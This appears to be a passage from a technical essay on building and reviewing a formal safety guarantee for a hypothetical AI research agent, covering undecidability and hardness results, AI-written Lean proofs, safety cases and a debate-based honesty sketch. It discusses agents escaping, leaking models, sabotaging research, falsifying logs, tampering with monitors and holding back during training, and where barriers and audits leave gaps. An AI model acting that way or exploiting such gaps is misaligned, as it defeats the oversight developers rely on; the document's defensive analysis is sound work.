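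The developer can formally state the claims for training and evaluation if the world model includes the training procedure, the grader and the sandbox. The phrases "has no connection" and "stops every copy" can become precise statements about the network and the shutdown system that outsiders can test.

The 0.1% is harder to support for training. It depends on how often an unfinished agent will try to escape and how many of its attempts the barriers will stop, and the developer has to estimate both before the run that would supply the data. Earlier runs help if their agents were similar. If the new agent is meant to be much more capable, the developer would do better to start with a smaller run, as OpenAI did in August, and continue only if its results support the estimates.

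## What a verifier can and cannot decide

Several of the agent's clauses are now formal or nearly so, such as the requirement that the gateway refuse every outgoing file that lacks two valid signatures. A general verifier would be a program that determines, for every system and every limit φ, whether the system can ever violate φ. No such program can exist, but this doesn't establish that nobody can guarantee alignment, as several recent papers claim it does.

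### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Behaviour here means which outputs a program gives for which inputs, so the theorem doesn't cover facts about the code itself, such as its length.

The proof relies on an older result by Alan Turing, who showed that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose φ forbids sending an unsigned file, and suppose a verifier V always gives the right answer about φ:

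1. Take any program M and any input w.
2. Write a new program N. It first runs M on w in a sealed simulation, where M can't send anything, and then sends an unsigned file.
3. If M stops, N goes on to violate φ. If M runs forever, N never gets to the second part and never violates φ.
4. Ask V about N. The answer reveals whether M stops.

V would therefore do what Turing proved impossible, so V can't exist. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the general proof, which works the same way for other properties.

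A program can still eventually find a violation, if one exists, by trying more and more inputs for more and more steps. If none exists, it will search forever, and in general nobody can tell when to stop.

This also limits what people can prove. In any reliable formal system, some programs that never violate φ have no proof of this. No verifier can decide every case, but one could if all these programs had proofs. It would search for a violation and for a proof at the same time, and one of the searches would always succeed.

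But Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that works for all programs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that it may still be possible to decide whether one particular function has a property. Program N is hard to judge only because M could be anything. If M prints "hello" and stops, N will clearly send the file.

### The cost of checking a finite network

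Turing's result also assumes unlimited memory, which the research agent doesn't have. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a transformer with finite precision can't carry out every computation. A verifier could in principle check every state of a finite system, so the obstacle is the amount of computation this would take.

Katz and colleagues, who verified the collision-avoidance networks, also proved that checking simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a violation is quick to confirm once found, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

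*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows where the difficulty comes from by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has many variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A single base-4 number encodes each candidate solution, using the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, true, false, true becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64, or about 0.453. The network takes this number as input and outputs zero exactly when the candidate meets every condition. A verifier that could quickly tell whether the network ever outputs zero on such numbers could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle, including one with 100 variables and about 10^30 candidate solutions.

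*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem is still NP-complete for networks with only four nodes per layer, as long as they can have many layers.

Transformers can be even harder to check. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified kind in which each position in a text draws on exactly one other position. Deciding whether any text, of any length, makes such a transformer give a certain answer is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. This is because a fairly small transformer can count up to 2^(2^N), which is about 10^308 when N is 10, and the shortest text that triggers the answer can be similarly long.

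A real agent reads texts of limited length, so it could never receive a trigger that long. This limit helps only a little, because there are still too many texts to test one by one. If the agent can read a million tokens and there are 100,000 possible tokens, the number of different million-token texts is a 1 followed by five million zeros.

These results describe the worst case. Katz and colleagues still proved useful properties of their own networks. Großmann, who argues that alignment isn't solvable, concedes that such results don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

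### Papers that apply these limits to alignment

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines the limits into a trilemma. No verifier can be sound, complete and fast for all systems, although any two of the three are possible. The argument uses the hardness results above and a statistical limit. A fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and a safe system and an unsafe one might behave the same way on all of them.

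Agarwal's example is a program that outputs 1 whenever its input is above a threshold θ. The program counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Programs with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same outputs except on inputs between those numbers, so a tester who tries no inputs in that range can't tell them apart. The statistical argument therefore limits testing, but it doesn't limit a verifier that can read the program, which only has to compare θ with 0.05.

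Gumbau Mezquita has a theorem with the same restriction. For any verifier that looks at outputs on a finite set of inputs, he constructs a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but it doesn't apply to a proof about the system's code.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can have all three properties in their title. Their definitions are strict:

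- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

In the simplest version of the proof, the system judges whether programs always stop. Someone writes a program that runs the system on the program's own code. If the system outputs "always stops", the program runs forever, and otherwise the program stops at once. A safe system can't output "always stops" for this program, because that would be false. The program therefore stops, and people who trust the system can prove that it does. They have solved a problem that the system can't solve, so the system isn't an AGI.

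The proof is correct, but the research agent could meet this definition of safety and still leak a model, or fail it by telling a lie without ever leaking anything. The limitation is also mild, because the system has to answer "don't know" about a program that someone built around its own answers. Panigrahy and Sharan note that real deployments could use looser definitions that their theorem doesn't rule out.

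Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that modify themselves. He describes an update rule that turns each program into its successor, and a set P of acceptable behaviours. No algorithm, he proves, can decide for every program whether the update leaves its status unchanged, acceptable or not. He assumes that:

- a program that never outputs anything is unacceptable, and updating it doesn't make it acceptable;
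- the update makes at least one acceptable program unacceptable;
- programs with the same behaviour have successors with the same behaviour.

The first assumption doesn't hold for a limit like "never leaks a model", because a program that does nothing satisfies it, but a small change to the proof would fix that. The last assumption doesn't hold for retraining, because two networks with different weights can give the same outputs and still behave differently after the same training.

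The theorem doesn't imply Gumbau Mezquita's main conclusion, that nobody can certify in advance that an acceptable system will stay acceptable unless its behaviour has stopped changing. An update rule that always replaces the program with one that never outputs anything meets all three assumptions, yet anyone can predict that the successor will be unacceptable. He also grants that the theorem may not apply if the system can choose only from a small, fixed set of updates.

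*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws an even stronger conclusion, arguing from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. That may be true, but the developer doesn't need to predict what the agent will send to know that the gateway will refuse it.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) calls perfect AI safety through machine learning "logically impossible". He counts a system as safe only if someone has proved it harmless for every possible input, and he argues that checking this is coNP-complete, or about as hard as proving that a logic puzzle has no solution. The research agent's failure budget makes a weaker claim about how often failures happen, which anyone can estimate by sampling without solving a coNP-complete problem. The estimate takes 600 million test runs, a number that comes from statistics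 rather than the network's complexity.

A filter on the agent's outputs can produce a safe policy even if safe policies are vanishingly rare, just as rounding a number picked at random from a line always gives a whole number, though the number picked is almost never whole. Yao also argues that safe policies have measure zero, so that finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target, but this applies only to picking policies at random.

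### Verifiers that reject some safe systems

The theorems do exclude a verifier that gives the right answer for every system, but a developer can manage without one. Suppose a verifier accepts a program only if every instruction that sends data goes through the gateway. It will reject some harmless programs, such as one with a forbidden instruction in a part that never runs, but the programmer can delete that part and try again. This verifier is sound but incomplete, like the gates that approve successors only with a proof.

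This works well for programs that people write with the verifier in mind, but it doesn't yet work for the agent's network. No theorem rules out a sound verifier that would accept some useful agent, but nobody has built one for limits like those in the agent's guarantee.

### Machines that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem rules out a verifier for arbitrary AI systems, but argue that developers should build particular systems that can be checked. In their view, developers could start with parts that provably have the desired property and combine them in ways that preserve it, and should also make sure that the system always halts.

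An ordinary neural network halts because each layer takes a fixed amount of computation. If its input has L bits, a verifier can check all 2^L inputs. An agent calls the network in a loop that may never end. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, proposes a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. It suggests limiting the check to about 2^80 steps. If each step checked one input, that would cover inputs of 80 bits, or ten letters of ordinary text.

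Gumbau Mezquita objects that halting only moves the problem. A verifier can check one finite system, though this may take an enormous amount of computation. But a theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot implies that no algorithm can check a limit across all possible finite systems. This matters little for the research agent, because its guarantee covers one cluster and the developer has to approve each successor separately.

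A better objection is that a limit can be uncheckable even for programs that always halt. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, discusses a large class of such programs and notes that no algorithm can decide whether one of them ever outputs zero. This is because, for any program M, we can write a second program that reads a number t, runs M for t steps, and outputs 0 if M has stopped by then and 1 if it hasn't. The second program always halts, but it outputs 0 for some t exactly when M eventually stops. The same argument applies if the program sends an unsigned file instead of outputting 0, so the limit in the agent's guarantee is undecidable for always-halting programs too.

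Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, shows that the questions that remain decidable for programs like these are the ones a verifier could answer from finitely many outputs and an upper limit on the program's size. Whether a program ever violates φ usually isn't one of them if inputs can be arbitrarily long, so the developer has to limit the length of the inputs as well as the number of steps.

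Melo and colleagues' more practical proposal is a filter, in which a judge program checks each output and replaces any that breaks the rules with a harmless default. The whole system then follows the judge's rules whatever the network does, so the developer has to verify only the judge. The gateway is a filter of this kind. Melo and colleagues concede that the main difficulty is writing the judge, and that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make a system aligned.

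### Shorter proofs need a better understanding of the network

The length of a proof about the network itself depends on how well people understand what the network does. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a short list, and tried 102 ways of proving a lower bound on each one's accuracy.

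The simplest proof is to run the transformer on every possible list, which gives its exact accuracy. There are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and each additional number in the list multiplies the number of runs by 64.

A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the transformer works, for example that it attends more to larger numbers and copies the one it attends to most. The prover can then group the lists by their largest and next-largest numbers, which leaves at most 4,096 pairs, and work out the worst case for each pair. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the transformer, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter limits.

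The main difficulty was the part of the network that the explanation left out. A proof has to cover the worst case for all of it at once. If 1,000 unexplained terms could each shift an answer by up to 0.01, the proof has to allow for a total shift of 10, even though random shifts of that size would typically add up to only about 0.3. These allowances grow as they pass from one part of the network to the next.

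Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later applied the method to networks that combine rearrangements of five objects, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). Their explanation led to a proof of at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network had sounded plausible but gave no useful lower bound on accuracy, so compact proofs are a good test of whether people really understand a network. But these networks have one hidden layer and only 14,400 possible inputs, which makes them far simpler than the research agent.

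### AI-written proofs

Writing proofs is becoming much less laborious. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic published the proof in September. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days to produce a checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The work also revealed errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

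These proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a small, fixed program called the kernel checks every step, so nobody has to trust the agents that wrote them. This also answers Gumbau Mezquita's argument that anything able to supervise a general AI must itself be a general AI that needs supervision. The kernel can check proofs written by systems far more capable than itself.

This makes proofs about the gateway, the shutdown system and the access rules much easier for the research agent's developer to produce, but it helps less with proofs about the network. Even the best prover can find a short proof only if one exists, and most complexity theorists believe that some networks obey a simple limit that has no short proof. For other networks, a short proof may exist but depend on an explanation that nobody has found.

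Someone also has to supply the right statement to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to state: for whole numbers n above 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A mathematician can read the Lean version and see that it matches. "No copy of a model leaves the cluster" is harder to formalize because it needs definitions of a copy, a model and the cluster. An error in any of them could result in a valid proof of the wrong claim.

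*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) introduces LeanTrail, a tool that uses a language model to help judge whether a Lean project has proved what a paper claims. It correctly classified about 92% of 98 items from three projects. According to its documentation, people should confirm a favourable result before relying on it. LeanTrail recognises gaps that the prover has marked as unfinished, but it doesn't reject a proof that fills a gap by declaring a new axiom. A project could therefore declare as an axiom that the gateway works and offer that as the proof.

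*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) deals with this by listing every axiom that a certificate uses. The certificates cover the computations around a language model, not the model itself. In one test, Lean checked whether an agent's proposed actions met written conditions before letting them run. This check blocked 67% of the unsafe actions inserted for the test and no harmless ones, while a simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The remaining third got past Lean because the conditions didn't cover them, so better proving would not have stopped them.

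A developer can test a formal statement before trying to prove it. Engineers could write 20 faulty gateways, each of which lets an unsigned file out in a different way. If the statement is true of any of them, it is wrong. This test can't show that the statement is right, but it takes little work and can find mistakes that a reader might miss.

### The agent's clause on verification

The developer should separate what it proves from what it only tests:

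> For each claim in this guarantee, the developer states whether the evidence is a proof, a test or an audit. The developer proves the claims about the gateway, the shutdown system and the access rules, and never presents a test of the network as a proof. AI systems may write proofs, but a fixed proof checker that the agent cannot change must accept them. If a verifier rejects a claim, runs out of time or cannot decide, the developer treats the claim as unproved. Two people who did not write the proof read the formal statement, every definition and every axiom, and confirm that the statement is false for a set of deliberately faulty systems. The agent does not write or choose the statements. Every run has a fixed limit on input length and number of steps. The chance that a formal statement fails to express its clause counts towards the 0.5% allowed for all assumptions.

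The developer can state formally that a verifier is sound, because soundness only relates the verifier's answers to a specification and a world model. If the verifier is a small proof checker, outsiders can also confirm that it is sound by reading the code or running a second checker that someone else wrote. The two readers have to use their own judgement to decide whether the formal statement expresses what people meant by the clause, because that is not a formal question.

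## Joining the parts and finding the gaps between them

The developer now has a proof about the gateway, test results for the agent and a long list of assumptions. None of these alone shows that the chance of a severe violation is at most 1%. A safety case has to show how together they support that figure. It can fail even if every part is sound, because there may be a harm that none of the parts covers.

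### How a safety case holds together

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues list four components of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Their sample objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in 10 million. That is 100,000 times stricter than the research agent's 1%, though for a much worse harm. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the system counts as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. A list of good practices is not a safety case, because it doesn't explain why following them is enough.

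Many engineers write the argument as a tree. Each claim either splits into smaller claims or rests on evidence, with an explanation for each connection. For example, a proof about the gateway's code can support the claim that no unsigned file leaves the cluster, but only if the installed gateway runs that code and every outgoing connection passes through it. An inspection can support the first condition, and the world model can support the second. If a forgotten cable bypassed the gateway, the argument would fail even though the proof would still be valid.

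Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, found a published safety case template that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. Without that argument, a reader can't see why the results should be enough to support the claim.

*Safety Cases* sorts the arguments into four kinds:

- Inability: the system couldn't do the harm even without restrictions.
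- Control: the restrictions prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could do the harm but won't.
- Deference: a credible AI adviser judges the system safe.

The research agent is too capable for an inability argument, and the developer can't defer to the adviser without first arguing that the adviser is trustworthy. So the developer has to rely on control arguments to cover leaks through the gateway, and mostly on trustworthiness arguments to cover sabotage.

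There is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, as Buhl and colleagues concede. Critics say safety cases can create false assurance, but practitioners mostly consider them effective.

### A worked case: honesty through debate

The closest published model for the research agent comes from the UK AI Security Institute. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that does AI research in an offline data centre. Developers send in a question, the agent works on it for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The main worry is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

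The developers train the agent through debate. A prover breaks its answer into smaller claims, and an estimator assigns each one a probability. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it says is wrong, and the two debate that claim in the same way, until what remains is simple enough for a judge. The judge is a model that imitates human judgement, and training rewards the winner. The safety case has four main claims:

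| Claim | What would support it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate well | A proof that efficient good players exist, signs that training has levelled off, and evidence that the agent isn't holding back | How to get evidence that the agent isn't holding back |
| Debating well means giving mostly correct answers | A proof about the debate rules, and trials of human judges | Whether judges make systematic errors, and whether small errors in the probabilities change the result |
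| The agent stays about as honest in use | Continued training on its debated answers | What to do where even a few errors are too many |
| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | Threat models, and a calculation of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Subtly misleading papers, and coordination across resets |

An agent holds back if it avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce that strategy. The sketch omits evidence in a few places, including for the assumption that small errors in the probabilities don't matter.

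*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has since supplied part of the missing evidence. Under older debate rules, a dishonest debater could break an easy question into claims so hard that neither side could find the mistake. The paper proves that under its new rules, an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, with comparable computing effort. An honest prover can also win if it can find an argument that doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. If it can't, the protocol rejects a true answer, which makes the agent less useful but not less safe.

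An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined this stability condition, and three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error. A safety case built on the earlier version would have had a gap that no test of the agent could reveal.

The new proof also covers only whether the debate reaches the right answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win honestly and still use its choice of arguments to pass on other information.

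The fourth claim needs more care than it gets in the sketch. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per question, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. The agent will average 10 bad actions per question. If these are independent, the chance of 50 or more on one question is less than one in a billion billion. But an agent that takes no bad actions on four questions out of five and 50 on the fifth has the same average, and it would sabotage a fifth of the papers. The developer therefore needs a limit on how errors cluster as well as on their average.

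The research agent's limits are even stricter, because a single leak breaches them. Buhl and colleagues say that their third and fourth claims do not hold in such cases, and that nobody can yet make a strong alignment argument from the sketch.

### Two changes that are safe only separately

The debate sketch also covers a second copy of the system, which only advises staff. The sketch needs an extra claim that using the two copies together adds no risk, because this doesn't follow from separate claims about each copy.

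*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) proves a similar point about programs that decide whether an AI agent may act on a piece of data. In the paper's example, an agent tries to approve a transaction. The transaction's record is labeled as coming from a credit check and shows a risk score of 0.46, and the policy allows approval up to 0.60. But the record may actually come from a sanctions screen, where the limit is 0.08 lower, and the true score may be up to 0.10 higher.

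| Source of the record | Score is 0.46 | Score is really 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit check, limit 0.60 | Safe | Safe |
| Sanctions screen, limit 0.52 | Safe | Unsafe |

A program that checks each error separately approves the transaction, because either error alone is harmless. The same happens for every score above 0.42 and up to 0.50. Delattre and colleagues found such cases in 3.5% to 12% of the records in their main tests, though they haven't measured how common they are in deployed agents. They fix this by checking every combination of errors. This is fast when there are few possible sources of error and the policy is a program, but 20 changes that may or may not happen have about a million combinations.

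This could happen with the research agent's web access. The agent is allowed to request ten addresses per run, which limits what it can leak to about 25 megabytes a year. Suppose an imitation of the developer's model must be at least 60 megabytes to be worth stealing. One team doubles the number of addresses, which raises the limit to 50 megabytes, still below 60. Another team finds a way to shrink the imitation to 30 megabytes, still above 25. Each team can correctly show that its change is safe under the old conditions. With both changes, the agent could leak up to 50 megabytes a year, which is more than the 30 needed for the imitation.

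### What separate confidence figures add up to

Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in each of five clauses, and the guarantee needs all of them. If the clauses fail independently, the chance that all five hold is 0.9^5, or about 59%. If no two clauses would fail together, the five 10% doubts add up and the chance is 50%. If one mistake would make all five fail together, the chance is still 90%. A reviewer who knows just the separate figures can therefore conclude only that the chance is at least 50%.

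A reviewer may give each clause a 90% chance of holding, assuming that the previous clauses hold. The chance that all five hold is then 59%, whether or not the doubts are independent. Without assuming that the previous clauses hold or that the doubts are independent, the reviewer would need 99.8% confidence in each clause to be sure of at least 99% for all five.

Shared causes of failure therefore help when the developer needs every clause to hold, although they weaken backups.

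The research agent's guarantee allows 0.5% for false assumptions. That allowance has to cover assumptions about the agent's motives, the resemblance between tests and real jobs, the world models, the approval of successors, and the wording of the formal statements. Approval of successors already takes up 0.1%, so if the other four share the rest equally, each gets 0.1%. An audit that starts from a 10% chance of a dangerous motive would then have to catch more than 99% of such motives, whereas 95% would be enough if the whole 0.5% were available for motives.

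*AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases* includes an optimistic scenario in which favourable evidence lowers the chance that a system is scheming, or secretly working against its developer, to 3%. Reducing the risk from 3% to 0.25% would take further evidence that is about 13 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. Reducing it from 3% to 0.1% would take evidence that is about 31 times as likely.

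### Where verified software still fails

Software engineers know a lot about where strong proofs leave gaps. seL4, the operating system core mentioned earlier, had about 8,700 lines of C code when its developers first proved that the code met its specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including work on tools.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains outside:

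- about 340 lines of low-level assembly code on one type of processor;
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the system;
- the hardware, which has to work as the model predicts;
- other devices, which must not overwrite the core's memory;
- for the proof that secrets don't leak, channels missing from the model, such as the timing of operations.

The page advises readers who worry about the proof to worry about these assumptions instead. That seems right, especially now that AI systems can write the proofs. According to *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents verified xv6, a small operating system for teaching, in 102 days. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not including rented computers. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that the AI calls for a proof on seL4's scale would cost roughly $0.9 million to $1.8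 million, based on another proof-writing agent's average cost per problem. Even the higher figure is modest for a large AI developer, but it doesn't include the cost of checking the assumptions.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three verified systems that keep data consistent across several servers. They found 16:

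| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The specification | 2 | It allowed the system to carry out a repeated request twice |
| The verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make the tool accept an incorrect program |
| The unverified code that connects the system to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |

The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols in more than eight months of looking. This is good evidence for verification, since mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. Most of the 16 bugs they did find were in a few hundred lines of code where the verified part met the rest of the system. The study covered three research prototypes, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

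*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes a newer case of the same pattern. The author ran a verified compression program 105 million times on unusual inputs, and the program's own code produced no memory errors. The author still found two bugs outside what the proofs covered, one of them in the supporting software that every Lean program needs in order to run.

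The research agent's gateway could fail in the same way as the crashed server. If its proof assumes that a file arrives whole and with its signatures, the developer has to test what the real gateway does when only half a file arrives. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for these boundaries that detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found, so a developer that knows where to look can find many such errors.

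### The assembled guarantee

The clauses so far come to this:

| Clause | Statement | Status | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | The guarantee covers every copy of the agent, with its tools and programs, on the research cluster for one year or one million runs | Assumed: nothing outside this boundary acts as part of the agent | World models |
| Limits | A severe violation is a leaked model, a missing or false log entry about a later model, interference with a monitor, log or permission, or leaving the conditions | Assumed: the list covers what matters, apart from the stated omissions | Conditions |
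| Motives | The agent does not become more likely to take an action when it learns that the action is more likely to cause a severe violation | Assumed, with an outside audit as partial evidence | Limits, world models, stages |
| Attempts | The agent attempts a severe violation in at most one run in 2 million | Measured in 60 million test runs, and assumed for real jobs | Limits, motives, world models |
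| Barriers | At least 99 of every 100 attempts fail | Proved for unsigned files, but not for false log entries | Limits, world models, proofs |
| World models | The models allow everything that could happen on the cluster and at the gateway | Assumed, with weekly inspections and random audits | Conditions |
| Successors | The chance that any of at most ten approvals a year is wrong is at most 0.1% | Assumed, because no existing test supports this figure | All the others |
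| Stages | The chance of a severe violation is at most 0.1% in training and 0.1% in evaluation | Assumed for how often the agent tries to escape; proved and measured for the shutdown | Limits, world models, proofs |
| Proofs | Each formal statement means what its clause says | Assumed, after two people have read it | Limits, world models |
| Total | The chance of a severe violation during use is at most 1% | Calculated | All the others |

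The table shows a gap between the clauses on attempts and barriers. Sixty million test runs are enough only if barriers stop 99% of attempts, but no barrier can check whether a log entry is true. An agent that wrote one false entry in every 2 million runs would be within its limit on attempts but would have about a 39% chance of writing at least one during the year. Without a barrier, the developer would need 6 billion clean test runs to support the 0.5% figure.

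A separate program could record every change to the files and compare them with the agent's log. That would catch missing entries but not misleading descriptions. Until the developer has a better check, it should remove the agent's access to later models' code, data and tests, or state that the 1% doesn't cover false log entries. Removing that access would also make the agent much less useful.

The world models appear in almost every row, so a single mistake in them could undermine the proofs, the tests and the audit together. Interactions between agents are among the easier things for such a model to miss.

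### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can learn more from a few pointed questions than from rereading each clause:

- Would a bad agent satisfy the limits? The reviewer can describe a few harmful agents, such as one that logs a dangerous experiment truthfully, and check them against the text.
- What has to be true for this evidence to support this claim? If the answer isn't in the document, the argument is missing.
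- Does any claim support itself? The developer counts clean test runs from logs, and one of the limits forbids tampering with logs. An agent that altered them would break the limit and hide the breach, so the logs need protection that doesn't depend on the agent's good behaviour.
- Who tested the permitted changes in combination?
- What did the developer do to make the agent safe before testing it? Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in tests.
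- Has a second proof checker accepted the proofs? Lean (2026) notes that disagreements between independently written checkers expose bugs that neither would catch alone.
- Who has argued that the agent is dangerous, and what changed as a result?

*Safety Cases* recommends that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, and that reviewers read both. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not complement them, and that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected them. But *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* warns that people building an argument for safety may reason towards the conclusion they want. An opposing document therefore seems worth having, whatever it is called. OpenAI's rules for training runs already require a dissent report.

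### Signs of a hollow guarantee

The first sign to look for is a specification that someone has narrowed until it could be proved. Suppose the developer starts with "the agent doesn't leak our models". Nobody can prove this, so the drafter changes it to "the agent doesn't send out a model file", and then to "the gateway refuses unsigned files". The last statement is provable and useful, but the summary is misleading if it still says that the agent doesn't leak models, because the specification no longer covers web addresses, imitations or stolen signatures. A reviewer can ask for every earlier draft and the reason for each change.

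A guarantee can also rest entirely on one assumption. "If the agent has no harmful motives, it will not cause a severe violation on purpose" is nearly true by definition, so the guarantee is only as strong as the evidence about motives. Similarly, a guarantee may hold only because its world model leaves out the routes by which harm could happen.

Other signs are easier to spot. The developer may have chosen the tolerated risk after seeing the test results, or given a precise figure without showing the calculation. The document may contain no finding that would suspend the guarantee. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm a decision already made. A case for a system this new should have some gaps in its evidence, as the debate sketch does, and a reviewer should be suspicious of one that shows none.
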